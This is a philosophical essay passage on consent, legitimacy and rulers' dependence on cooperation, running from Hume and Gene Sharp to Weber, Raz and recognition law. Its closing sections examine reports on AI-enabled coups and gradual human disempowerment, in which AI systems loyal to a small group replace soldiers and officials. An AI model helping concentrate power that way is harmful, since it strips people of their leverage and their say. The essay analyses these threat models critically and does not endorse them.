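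*Hume, Bentham, and the Social Contract* (*Utilitas*, 1993) notes that Hume does not seem to have decided whether contract theory fails in principle or only in practice. A passage in the *Treatise* may reconcile his concession with the argument about promises. In it, he says that people who do expressly promise allegiance regard the promise as a separate obligation that adds force to one they already had. Consent could then be an excellent foundation for government without being a necessary one.

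### If order no longer needed obedience

Hume's reason for allegiance includes a factual claim that machines could make false. He holds that society needs government, and that government is "entirely useless without an exact obedience". If the island's machines prevented every theft and assault and took the taxes straight from the harvest, whatever the islanders did, the islanders would still need a government, but it could work without their obedience. Hume derives the duty to obey from the damage that general disobedience would do to society. If it did no damage, that reason for the duty would be gone.

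Hume thus supplies a bridge premise that favours the subjects, because a ruler who can keep order without their obedience has less claim to that obedience. He never drew this conclusion, but in *Of the measures of allegiance* he says that people obey government for security and protection, and that they are no longer bound when its oppression becomes intolerable: "The cause ceases; the effect must cease also." He was thinking of tyrants, under whom people lose the benefits of government. The islanders would keep those benefits and lose only their part in producing them, so applying the principle to them extends Hume's view.

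The duty might not end as soon as the ruler switched the machines on. Hume says that people are "mightily addicted to general rules" and still feel bound after the original reason has gone, until exceptions become common enough to form a rule of their own. Some obedience might also remain useful. If the islanders could bring back the thefts and assaults by sabotaging the machines, they would still have a duty not to, according to Hume's argument.

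The ruler might also keep a right to rule. Hume says this right consists only in holding authority continuously, with the support of society's laws and people's interests. A ruler whose machines keep the peace still serves those interests. He could then be entitled to enforce the law on people who had no duty to obey it, much like an army occupying a country after a just war.

If he used the machines to oppress the islanders, he would lose that right as well. Hume says a government imposes no obligation once it stops serving people's mutual advantage and security. He also thinks no one can deprive people of the right to resist "even in the most despotic governments", because they always have the same need to preserve themselves. The machines could make resistance hopeless, but on Hume's account the islanders would still have a right to resist.

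## The theory that rulers depend on cooperation, and why it speaks of consent

Hume used people's nearly equal strength to explain how the first rulers gained power, and the American political scientist Gene Sharp used it to explain how any ruler can lose power. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), Sharp writes that a ruler "has in his own person no more power than any other human being". The rest of a ruler's power must come from other people, who can stop supplying it.

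Étienne de La Boétie had already argued in the sixteenth century that tyrants fall once people stop serving them, and Sharp's contemporary Hannah Arendt held that power belongs to groups and lasts only while they act together. Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory of strikes, boycotts and other nonviolent action, and catalogued 198 methods. The theory is a causal claim about what keeps rulers in power, but Sharp states it in language that recalls Locke and concludes that "all government is based upon consent".

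### How rulers depend on other people

Sharp thinks a government's power is much more fragile than the granite mountain people often picture, which only a war or a violent revolution could shift. A government can act only while people pay its taxes, staff its offices and carry out its orders. Its rulers "become just other persons" if enough people stop doing these things and hold out against punishment.

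Rulers can punish people who refuse to cooperate, but Sharp replies that punishment also depends on obedience, since somebody has to make the arrests and guard the prisons. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, adds that something other than punishment must hold the ruling group itself together. Offenders are also harder to catch when many people are disobeying. Punishing people for refusing to do a job also doesn't get the job done. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, points out that a ruler who shoots the men who refuse to dig a ditch still doesn't have the ditch. A machine might dig it for him, however.

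According to Sharp, subjects' power to bring down a ruler depends on how many of them refuse to cooperate and how badly the ruler needs them. One person's refusal seldom threatens a ruler, so people usually have to act through trade unions, churches, villages and other groups that can make decisions independently of the state. A ruler who has broken up these groups can deal with his subjects one at a time, which is much how Hume's usurper survived.

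### Obedience from fear counts as consent

Sharp explains what he means by consent in "The role of consent", a section of his main book, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, an abridgement of that book, keeps the argument. Sharp argues that every reason for obeying, including fear of punishment, has to work through the subject's will. Someone who is threatened can still choose to take the punishment instead of obeying. In Sharp's example, a person ordered to go to jail obeys if she walks there, but not if the police drag her. He concludes that obedience is "essentially voluntary", and that because every government needs obedience, every government rests on consent.

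Sharp distinguishes "free consent", which people give because they think a ruler or a command deserves it, from "intimidated consent", which they give because they fear punishment. Obeying a government they dislike also counts as consent, he says, if they do so because they are unwilling to accept the consequences of refusing. McGuinness (1993) notes in *Gene Sharp's theory of power* that Sharp applies this even to totalitarian regimes whose subjects submit out of terror.

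Consent in this sense is almost the same as cooperation. It leaves out only what rulers can do to people without those people's help, such as moving them, locking them up or seizing their money.

The problem with the argument is the word "voluntary". Sharp has shown that people who obey a threat are themselves acting, but people usually mean more than this when they call an act voluntary, and much more when they call it consent. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gives the example of handing his wallet to a thief with a gun. He accepts that the thief has power over him, but not that the thief has a right to the money. Sharp could agree, since his theory isn't about rights. But by Sharp's definition, Wolff consented to the robbery. It would have been without his consent only if the thief had held him down and taken the wallet from his pocket.

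Sharp had good reason to stress that frightened people still make a choice. He was writing for people who might refuse to obey, and someone who thinks she has no choice but to obey will never consider refusing. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, finds Sharp's theory too simple to explain how society works but far more useful to activists than its more sophisticated rivals. But Sharp could have told his readers that they had a choice without saying that they had consented.

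### How the word misleads

*Why Do We Obey?*, a training text for activists, states: "All those who govern derive their power from the consent of the governed". The wording is very close to that of the Declaration of Independence, but it omits the word "just" and makes a quite different claim. The text adds that rulers can obtain this consent through terror. The signers of the Declaration would have regarded rule by terror as an obvious case of government without consent.

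Reference works can mislead in the same way. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, summarises Sharp as holding that subjects "acquiesce or tacitly consent" to a ruler. Tacit consent is Locke's term, and Locke held that it obliged even a traveller on the highway to obey the law. The people Sharp describes take on no duty by acquiescing.

Sharp sometimes adds to the confusion. In the 1990 paper, he says that subjects who reject their rulers' right to rule are withdrawing the "group consent" that makes the government possible. But people can reject a ruler's right to rule and still obey out of fear, and by Sharp's own definition they would still be consenting.

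Sharp's consent includes consent given under intimidation, which Locke would not count at all. That is why Locke's robber with the dagger gains no right to the estate. Sharp also treats consent as something people are doing now, so it ends when they stop, whatever they may have promised. For Locke, someone who has expressly consented cannot withdraw that consent while the government keeps its trust. If she joins a tax strike against such a government, she has withdrawn her consent in Sharp's sense but not in Locke's, and the strike might bring the government down even though, on Locke's account, she still owed it the tax.

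Every government that lasts has consent in Sharp's sense. Martin observes that Sharp often discusses the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, and emphasises how much support they had and how little resistance they met. If those governments had the consent of the governed, such consent cannot be what gives a government the right to rule. Sharp does not claim that it does. But a reader who learns from him that all governments rest on consent, and from the Declaration that consent makes power just, could conclude that all governments are just.

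### Whose consent does a ruler need?

McGuinness, a feminist critic of Sharp, places him in the social contract tradition. She quotes the political theorist Carole Pateman, who says that contract theorists wanted to know how one man's government of another could ever be legitimate. McGuinness says that Sharp asks the same question, but she states his version as how rulers come to have power, which is a different question. A historian could explain how a dictator gained power without showing that he had any right to it.

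McGuinness then draws on *The Sexual Contract* (1988), in which Pateman argues that the social contract rested on an earlier, unspoken contract that gave men rights over women. Marriage carried those rights into civil society, so women never gained the full standing of individuals who can make contracts. McGuinness infers that men's power over women does not rest on women's consent, and that women therefore cannot end it by withdrawing consent.

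This is a serious argument against a theory like Locke's, in which consent is an exercise of a free person's authority over herself. It has less force against Sharp's causal claim, because nobody needs any special standing to stop working. McGuinness accepts that women have often resisted successfully, but thinks their success must rest on something other than withdrawing consent. Her argument is still a strong reason to avoid Sharp's word "consent". If a woman submits to a man's violence because she is afraid, under Sharp's definition this would be intimidated consent, whereas most people would say her fear is why she did not consent.

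Another of her arguments does challenge the causal claim. It comes from a 1975 article in which Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer describe two kinds of ruler who do not need the consent of the people they oppress. One wants only land or resources, and can kill or drive out the few people who live there. The other has enough troops to hold down a larger population. Lipsitz and Kritzer say that the occupiers of Norway in the Second World War held the country with about one soldier for every ten inhabitants. At a seminar on McGuinness's article, the peace researcher Howard Clark added the example of Kosovo, where Albanians made up 90% of the population and were refusing to cooperate with Serbian rulers who did not need their cooperation.

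Sharp's own exceptions help to explain these cases. He grants that a ruler can move people and seize their property without their obedience, so a ruler who wants nothing else from them does not depend on them. Such a ruler still needs soldiers who obey. Michael Randle, another member of the seminar, defended Sharp by saying that anyone who coerces others relies on a group that opponents may be able to break up. Martin likewise notes that Sharp counts the police and the army among those whose consent a ruler needs. McGuinness conceded at the seminar that she should have given Sharp more benefit of the doubt, but rightly replied that the victims cannot directly withdraw the soldiers' consent. Rulers may always have depended on somebody's cooperation, but not always on that of the people they oppressed. The phrase "consent of the governed" is particularly misleading in those cases, because the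 soldiers give the consent and other people suffer the results.

### Consent and social structure

Martin complains more broadly that Sharp's idea of consent is "individualistic and voluntaristic". Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects and asks why each subject obeys. Martin thinks this leaves out the institutions that make refusal difficult or useless. The workers in a factory could in principle all leave and start producing the same goods somewhere else, but the police would evict them if the new site belonged to someone else, and the old factory would hire replacements. A bureaucracy also does not divide neatly into rulers and subjects, since nearly everyone in it has both superiors and subordinates. Martin does not think that women could have "turned off" male domination simply by withdrawing their consent, because male domination also depends on upbringing, the division of labour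 and the threat of violence.

Sharp can answer part of this. He says that people need strong organisations before they can refuse effectively, and Martin acknowledges that the theory has room for much of what he wants to add. Martin also doesn't think that activists always need the missing analysis, since experienced ones often understand the local situation very well. But the factory example shows that an employer can depend on having workers without depending on any particular workers. Each worker is free to leave, in Sharp's sense, but has little leverage.

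In *Transformative Nonviolence, Power and Social Change*, Atack (2016) raises a related problem about where consent comes from. He draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that a ruling class stays in power partly because other people come to see its rule as inevitable and desirable. Schools, newspapers and daily work routines help produce this acceptance. Atack thinks consent theory makes the relation between rulers and ruled look like a fairly transparent contract, even though economic and political structures have already limited what people can choose. He had earlier added Michel Foucault's idea of "micro-power", which places power in everyday relationships as well as in large institutions.

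For Sharp, how people came to accept a ruler mainly affects how hard it will be to get them to stop cooperating. Acceptance absorbed at school supports a ruler just as well as acceptance people have thought through. The difference matters more to whether anyone has authorised the ruler. Gramsci's argument casts doubt even on what Sharp calls free consent. People may support a ruler sincerely and without fear because it has never occurred to them that anyone else could rule, like Hume's merchant, who believed he was born the king's subject.

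### Complicity in Thoreau and Gandhi

The most important moral implication of the claim that rulers depend on cooperation concerns the people who cooperate. If my work helps keep an unjust ruler in power, I may share responsibility for what he does, and I may have a duty to stop.

The American writer Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax. His government permitted slavery and was at war with Mexico. *Gandhi on the Theory of Voluntary Servitude* (Sharp, 1962) reprints a passage from Thoreau's later essay, "Resistance to Civil Government". In it, Thoreau says it would be less violent for a thousand men to refuse to pay their taxes than to pay them, because the money enables the state to "shed innocent blood". When a tax collector asks what he should do, Thoreau tells him to resign.

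Mohandas Gandhi, who had read Thoreau, applied the same reasoning to British rule in India. "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them", he wrote in 1909. Indians had traded with the East India Company and used its army in their own quarrels. He especially blamed Indian lawyers, because the British could not rule without courts or run the courts without Indian judges and pleaders. Gopi Nath Dhawan, one of his interpreters, draws the moral conclusion that a victim who goes on tolerating a wrong becomes "an accessory to the tyrant's misdeeds".

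Gandhi compared the subjects of an unjust government to pupils at a school whose headmaster runs it immorally. The pupils must leave, and the subjects must withdraw their cooperation, wholly or in part. He said his speeches were meant to make people ashamed to help a government that had "forfeited all title to respect or support". In this account, the government loses its title through its own injustice, and its subjects' refusal to help is a response to that loss rather than its cause.

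The argument about complicity requires only that the ruler is doing serious wrong, that my work contributes to it, and that I can reasonably be expected to stop. It applies whether or not the ruler has a right to rule. If a government with every right to rule started an unjust war, a worker in a weapons factory would have a strong reason to leave. Someone who mends roads for a usurper with no right to rule may be doing nothing wrong, provided the roads do not help the usurper oppress anyone. Consent to a government would not settle whether it is wrong to work for it either. Simmons's example of the man who promises to help with a murder suggests that nobody can bind himself to take part in a serious wrong.

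### When is it reasonable to expect people to stop?

Sharp's broad use of "voluntary" can lead readers to blame people who obey under threat. Someone who obeys to save her life is making a choice, but she is not necessarily to blame for it. Responsibility also depends on what she knows, what she has been threatened with and what else she could do. Gandhi demanded a great deal of people. He thought Indians who submitted because they were unwilling to lose their lives or property were parties to their own subjection. It seems fairer to say this of a prosperous lawyer who could have found other work than of a peasant whom soldiers would have shot.

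Refusing can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. McGuinness observes that someone who looks after children cannot safely withhold care as a weapon, because the children would suffer first. At the seminar on her article, Bob Overy, who had written a thesis on Gandhi, recalled that the first boycott Gandhi started in the independence struggle took children out of the schools. It freed many young people to work for independence, but some of them later blamed Gandhi and never recovered from losing their education. A duty to stop helping a government therefore competes with duties to the people who depend on one's work.

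The size of a person's contribution also matters. Suppose the island's ruler needs 300 workers and has 400. The first 100 could refuse without bringing the government down. If responsibility depends only on the difference a person makes, no single worker has much reason to stop unless others will too. Thoreau, however, held that a man need not devote his life to ending an injustice but must at least not support it. On that view, each of the 400 has a reason to refuse even if the government survives, because each is taking part in what it does.

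Thoreau's reason also weakens as the support becomes slighter. A guard who fires on a crowd gives the ruler a great deal of help. The potter who sells the guard a mug gives very little, and an islander who grows vegetables for her own table may give none. If machines took over the farming and the guarding, most of the islanders would become more like her. They would have less support to withhold, and so less of a duty to withhold it. They might still have a duty to hide the ruler's victims or speak out for them, but that duty would come from the victims' need for help, not from the islanders' own complicity. The ruler would have no more right to rule than before. A single engineer who kept the machines running would bear more responsibility than any of the 60 guards they had replaced.

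## Views that tie legitimacy to belief or to effective control

Locke and Simmons separate a ruler's right to rule from his hold on power. Two other common views connect these more closely. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a ruler is legitimate, and many lawyers and philosophers think a government must be in control before it can have any authority. Machines could reduce a ruler's need for that belief and increase his control, so on these views machines might seem to affect who has the right to rule.

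### Legitimacy as belief

Max Weber gave the best-known definition. The blog post *Weber II* (2021) quotes him describing the state as "a relation of men dominating men", supported by legitimate violence, by which he means violence "considered to be legitimate". People may consider a ruler legitimate because of long custom, because they have faith in him personally, or because he holds office under laws they trust.

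Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies a similar definition to AI systems that rank speech, filter job applicants and sort benefit claims. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that someone is exercising it rightfully, which makes it a matter of "recognition, not metaphysical correctness". An AI system could therefore be safe and perfectly benevolent and still lack legitimacy if the public did not accept its authority. Abiri thinks something like this has already happened with social media. The platforms gave far more people a chance to be heard, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should have so much power.

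Abiri recommends making rules for AI through institutions that people already accept, giving reasons in familiar forms, and letting people appeal. Some of this would be worth doing even if it had no effect on anyone's beliefs. For example, an appeal that corrects a wrong decision is good even if nobody else hears about it.

Abiri cites the political theorist David Beetham for this definition, but Beetham's view was different. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham held that power is legitimate not because people believe it is, "but because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". Suppose the islanders think that only an elected ruler has a right to rule, and their ruler wins an election by secretly miscounting the votes. He is legitimate on Weber's definition because the islanders believe he won, but not on Beetham's, because he fails their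 own test. Beetham's definition is better because it allows people to be mistaken about their ruler, though it gives no way to criticise the test itself.

Abiri says that voluntary compliance, cooperation and lasting policies all depend on people believing that their rulers are legitimate. If the island's 60 guards stop thinking that the ruler has a right to command them, he may fall. Once machines do the guards' work, he no longer needs them to believe this. His rule would then continue even if the islanders stopped believing he had a right to rule, but it would be illegitimate even by Weber's definition.

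In *Economy and Society*, Weber remarks that a ruler whose staff share his interests and whose subjects are helpless can drop even the pretence of legitimacy. Such a ruler still has to keep his staff on his side, but one with machines to do their work might not.

The ruler could also use machines to make people believe in him. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) points out that governments already try to manage how the public sees them, and that AI could help tailor the message to each person. If this worked on every islander, the ruler would be fully legitimate in Weber's sense, but Simmons's example of the brainwashed prisoner suggests that it would give the ruler no right to rule.

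The British philosopher Bernard Williams, an important figure for political realists, tried to address this problem without returning to consent. He held that a state must provide order and be able to justify to its subjects how it does so. He added that their acceptance of the justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. By that test, belief in a ruler's legitimacy would be suspect at best if the ruler's own machines had instilled it.

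Some philosophers give people's support more moral weight than this. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, argues that citizens' affirmation of a state can itself license the state's use of force, but acknowledges the usual worry that a regime can win support in any number of ways. Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, adds that injustice can make the use of power illegitimate, and that people of average abilities may have no feasible way of detecting the injustice. The islanders might sincerely affirm a ruler whose machines were quietly taking extra grain from families who had once opposed him, but their support would not make the theft permissible. On Song's view, too, it matters whether people affirm the ruler, not whether he needs them to.

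### Does the belief produce obedience?

Researchers can test Weber's claim that belief supports rulers. The American psychologist Tom Tyler did so in Chicago and published the results in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) describes the study. In the spring of 1984, interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,575 randomly chosen residents for about 25 minutes each. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again, which let Tyler see how dealings with the police or courts in between had changed their views. He asked them how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting.

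Tyler compared three reasons for obeying: fear of getting caught, belief that the authorities are legitimate, and belief that the forbidden act is wrong. In a later summary, USInfo's *Obeying the Law in America*, he reports that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance. According to Hamilton, they mattered more than self-interest. People's view of the authorities' legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, including whether they could have their say, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

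Only part of this supports Weber. Someone who doesn't shoplift because she thinks stealing is wrong would behave the same way under a government she despised. Tyler also relied on people's own reports of their behavior. Hamilton adds that other statistical models might fit the data equally well, and that the results from the repeated interviews most need replication. She suspects the findings may hold only in stable modern democracies. She says that when people are short of potatoes, letting them complain freely may no longer gain the authorities any time.

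Later research on policing has not settled the matter. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, find that people who think the police treat them fairly tend to obey the law more. But they still see little evidence that fairer policing leads people to see the police as more legitimate and therefore to obey the law more. Causation could run the other way, for instance, since people who seldom break the law probably have more pleasant dealings with the police.

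Engel describes a laboratory experiment that raises another doubt. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organisations received it. The more influence they had, the more honestly they paid the tax. This might suggest that they respected a decision more because they had taken part in it. But most expected other people to choose organisations that the participants liked too. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants mainly wanted a say so that the money would go where they wanted.

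In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, the political scientist Xavier Márquez (2015) objects more generally that when social scientists explain obedience by legitimacy, they are referring to many different mechanisms, some inconsistent with one another. He would drop the word from such explanations and describe the mechanisms directly.

Márquez discusses one of them in a blog post, *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020). Senior Bolsheviks praised Stalin extravagantly in public. Márquez thinks the main effect of the praise was to make it harder for them to join forces against Stalin, so that he needed fewer true believers. When the rewards for flattery or the punishments for silence are large enough, opportunists flatter as loudly as loyalists do, so neither an observer nor the dictator can infer belief from praise. This is a good reason not to assume that people believe in every stable government. It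 does not show that belief never matters, since Tyler's study may have identified one of the mechanisms that Márquez wants social scientists to describe.

It also matters whose belief a ruler depends on. The National Party governed South Africa from 1948 to 1994. *Illegitimacy, Political Stability, and the Erosion of Alliances* describes how it kept power for decades despite a domestic crisis of legitimacy and a worldwide movement against apartheid. The black majority rejected its authority, but the party could rely on white voters, soldiers and officials. In Weber's terms, it was legitimate to only a minority of the people it ruled.

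In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react when a government hands work over to AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three short descriptions, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing risk in bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it and bringing benefits. A third group mentioned the benefits but added a warning that the government would become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

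When people read only about the benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their feeling of losing control also rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The warnings had a much larger effect, lowering trust below its level with human officials and raising the feeling of losing control from 4.14 to about 5.4. With human officials, 45.4% of people scored above the middle of that scale, compared with 81.6% of those who had read about dependence on AI.

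The researchers did not test an equally discouraging paragraph about human officials, so part of the drop in trust may be a reaction to bad news about any kind of government. They also did not ask whether people would obey less, and trusting a government is not quite the same as thinking it has a right to rule. If lower trust did lead to disobedience, the most automated governments would probably be damaged least, because they would have the fewest officials left who could refuse to work.

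### Control as a condition of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats legitimate authority as a special case of effective, or de facto, authority. In his view, rulers are justified by helping people do what they already have reason to do, and a ruler whom nobody heeds can't provide that help. The article on authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a state must be able to compel unwilling people to comply. Otherwise it could not keep order, and those who accept its authority could not count on it to do its job.

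These arguments make control necessary for authority but not sufficient. Similarly, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a legal system is valid only if people by and large follow it, but that their following it is not what makes it valid. Hobbes is the famous exception, since he thought that anyone able to keep order deserved obedience.

Suppose the islanders freely elect a council, and a rival with armed machines drives it out to sea. If authority requires control, the council may lose its authority because it can no longer settle disputes or protect anyone. But the rival does not gain that authority, and perhaps nobody on the island has any. If the rival had needed human guards, some of them might have sided with the council and brought it back. Machines could therefore make it harder for the people with the best claim to rule to meet the control condition. Locke would say that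 the islanders keep their right to restore the council however long that takes, and Raz's condition is consistent with this.

### Recognising governments that are in control

Governments face a practical version of this question when someone seizes power abroad. They must decide whether to recognise the new rulers, which means treating them as the government that speaks for the country. International lawyers have traditionally based the answer on who is in control.

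The classic case is the Tinoco arbitration of 1923. Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's minister of war, overthrew its government in 1917 and ruled until 1919. The restored government later cancelled his contracts, including an oil concession to a British-owned company and obligations to the Royal Bank of Canada. Britain brought claims on behalf of both companies. Costa Rica replied that Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government and so could not rely on that government's acts.

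The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, who was Chief Justice of the United States and a former president, ruled that Tinoco's regime had been a real government because it had run the country peacefully for about two years with the people's acquiescence. Taft gave little weight to several states' refusal to recognise it, because they had based that refusal on how Tinoco came to power, not on whether he controlled the country. Britain still lost both claims, because the bank had known that its money was for the private use of Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to flee, and the oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution.

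Taft was deciding whether Tinoco could make contracts that bound Costa Rica, not whether Costa Ricans had a duty to obey Tinoco or whether he had wronged them by seizing power. It is reasonable to let control settle the contract question, because foreigners have to deal with somebody, and people who trade honestly with a country's actual government should not lose everything when it falls. But the philosopher Thomas Pogge objects that this rule lets anyone who seizes a country borrow in its name and sell its resources, which rewards coups and helps oppressive rulers stay in power. The rule also gives such rulers an income that does not depend on their subjects' work.

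Lawyers have described control in different ways. Under an older test, a new government had control if most of the population habitually obeyed it and seemed likely to continue. By 1951 the British government instead considered whether a regime effectively controlled most of the territory and seemed likely to keep it. In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, partly because people kept mistaking recognition for approval.

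States do not always follow either test. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 and has controlled nearly all of Afghanistan since. For almost four years no state formally recognised it as the government, largely because of how it treats women and girls, whom it bars from secondary schools and universities. Russia became the first to recognise it in July 2025. No other state had followed by the end of that year, although China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted Taliban ambassadors. The United Nations had repeatedly put off deciding whether the Taliban could take Afghanistan's seat. So control has not been enough to win general recognition. Russia's recognition also did not give Afghan women a duty to obey the Taliban if they had none before.

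Control has not always been necessary for recognition either. During the Second World War, Britain still recognised the Norwegian government in exile in London while German troops held Norway. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, other states continued to treat him as president, and in 1994 the United Nations Security Council authorised force to restore him.

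### A government that machines obey and people resist

Suppose the island's machines carry out every order the ruler gives. They bring in the harvest and lock up anyone who attacks them. The 1,000 islanders think he has no right to rule, and they refuse to do anything he says.

The ruler is illegitimate by Weber's definition. He has what Weber called power, since he can get his way despite resistance, but not domination, which requires that people obey his commands. He may not even have de facto authority. Hart's definition requires officials who believe in his right to rule, but machines now do the officials' work, and we are assuming they have no opinion about it. Austin's definition requires most people to obey, and nobody on the island does. If the islanders obeyed out of fear, the ruler would have de facto authority by Austin's definition but still not by Hart's.

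Raz's claim that legitimate authority has to be effective is a bridge premise linking disobedience to legitimacy. If it is right, the ruler also lacks legitimate authority, because he can't get any of the islanders to act on his directives. But he fails Raz's condition only because the islanders do not obey him. If they all chose to follow his laws, he would meet it even though he did not need their obedience. Before he had the machines, a general refusal would have ended both his authority and his power, but now it ends only his authority.

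The two legal tests give opposite answers because the ruler controls the territory and seems likely to keep it, but nobody habitually obeys him. Taft's reasoning does not settle the matter, because Tinoco had both control and the people's acquiescence. The law of war offers a closer comparison, since it holds that an occupying army does not become sovereign by controlling a territory whose people reject it. Other states could treat the island's ruler the same way. If they looked only at control, he could sell the harvest abroad and borrow money in the islanders' name even though no islander had ever obeyed him.

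## What the arguments about AI and rulers' need for people establish

Several recent writers expect AI to put real rulers in a position like that of the imaginary island's ruler. Most of the steps in their arguments are causal. The moral steps come at different points, and writers sometimes use moral language to make a causal claim.

### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a research organisation's report on the danger that one person or a small group could take over a country with the help of AI. Its central argument runs as follows:

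1. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and this spreads power through society. (Causal)
2. AI that surpasses the top human experts, together with robots, could do all of these people's work. (Causal)
3. Such systems could be loyal to a single person or a small group. (Causal)
4. That person or group could therefore take over a country, and keep it, without many other people's cooperation. (Causal)
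5. Taking over a country in this way would be "wholly illegitimate". (Moral)

The fifth step does not follow from the first four, and Forethought does not claim that it does. A coup carried out by ten thousand willing soldiers would also be illegitimate, since having soldiers gives nobody a right to rule. Forethought also worries that the new rulers could commit atrocities or stay in power indefinitely, and that strikes and civil disobedience might no longer affect them. Lost leverage matters a great deal to these worries, but they are about how people would fare under the new rulers, who would have no right to rule in any case.

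Forethought also grants that the leaders of existing institutions have "legitimate authority", which is partly why it finds it hard to specify which of their orders an AI system should refuse. Its argument does not imply that an elected president becomes a usurper merely by needing fewer officials, though she would become one if she used the AI systems that replaced them to stay in office after losing an election.

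The third step depends on what developers and governments decide. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ordinary ethical norms. At least one developer, Anthropic, has tried to do this. The constitution it wrote for its model Claude, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

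If government and military systems reliably followed a rule like that, a ruler could replace every soldier and official with them and still face refusals. But the rule is useless without some standard of legitimacy, because Claude could not judge whether a leader's power was legitimate from the number of people the leader needs.

### States that no longer have to give people what they want

Forethought is mainly worried about someone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that needs no plot. Companies adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, and states adopt it to keep up with other states and to run their administrations more cheaply. The paper makes six claims:

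1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. (Causal)
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought. (Causal)
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. (Causal)
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. (Causal)
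5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse. (Causal)
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events (causal), and this would be an existential catastrophe (moral).

For states, the paper looks at taxes, security and law. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines did the policing, it would have less to fear from a mutiny. Citizens might be unable to understand laws that AI had drafted and interpreted. Redistributing the profits would help people pay their bills, but it would also give the state leverage over them, because they would depend on its payments and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

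The paper calls a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. A footnote says the paper does not try to settle whether such systems are "ethical or just". This limit is sensible, because a system can be aligned in this sense without being legitimate. A conqueror who gave the islanders everything they wanted would be well aligned, though nobody had authorised him. Even the moral part of the sixth claim is about how badly things could go for humanity, not about who has a right to rule.

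One of the paper's scenarios does bear on authorisation. In it, people still vote, but neither they nor their politicians control the important decisions any longer. If elections are how people authorise a government, voters there have authorised representatives who no longer decide anything, so the government may fall short of the consent standard. The same would be true if unelected human advisers had taken over the decisions. Authorisation depends on who makes the decisions, whether or not the government still needs the voters' labour.

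Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a related moral judgment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She imagines a future in which a small group rules well enough that everyone else lives comfortably on state payments. She thinks it would still be much less good than a future with proper representation and public deliberation. Her reason is that people should have a voice in decisions, so her judgment doesn't depend on whether rulers still need workers.

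### A formula for having a say

Borretti calls a group "empowered" if it has a say in the political order of the state it lives in. At first he supposes that this takes violence and coordination. But voters in modern democracies have a say, and they do not generally threaten anyone with violence. He concludes that they can use their work instead, since an army runs out of food if everyone stops working. His revised formula is:

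power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate and could not act together. Workers in industrial societies could do both. Soviet citizens did vital work and had modern means of communication, but the state watched and censored those so closely that people could not organise. Borretti expects people after AI to be educated and in constant contact, with no vital work to withhold. His argument can be set out like this:

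1. A group has a say in politics if and only if it can fight or withhold vital work, and can also coordinate. (Causal)
2. AI will do the vital work, and machines will defeat anyone who fights. (Causal)
3. AI surveillance will prevent people from coordinating. (Causal)
4. Most people will therefore have no say in politics. (Causal)
5. They will have no way to withdraw "the consent of the governed". (Causal if consent means cooperation, moral if it means authorisation)

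Since the formula requires both leverage and coordination, losing either would be enough to lose power, so Borretti's argument doesn't need its third step. The first step is the most doubtful, because he admits that priests have had power without fighting or working, and says that the formula is not a complete theory of politics. He also remarks that baby boomers are the most powerful group in every Western country although they don't have jobs.

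Borretti's best defence is that leverage is shared. Podcasters and office workers benefit from the ability of lorry drivers and dockers to stop the economy, and pensioners presumably do too. This explains why democracies have survived the move to service work, but Borretti dislikes the explanation because it is hard to falsify. It implies that a democracy could stay healthy until machines took over the last of the material work, and then collapse. If so, the health of today's democracies neither counts against his forecast nor confirms it.

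Borretti drops the word "physically" when he repeats his claim about withdrawing consent. If by consent he still means cooperation, he is right or nearly right. People could still refuse to work, but the ruler would no longer need anything they could withhold.

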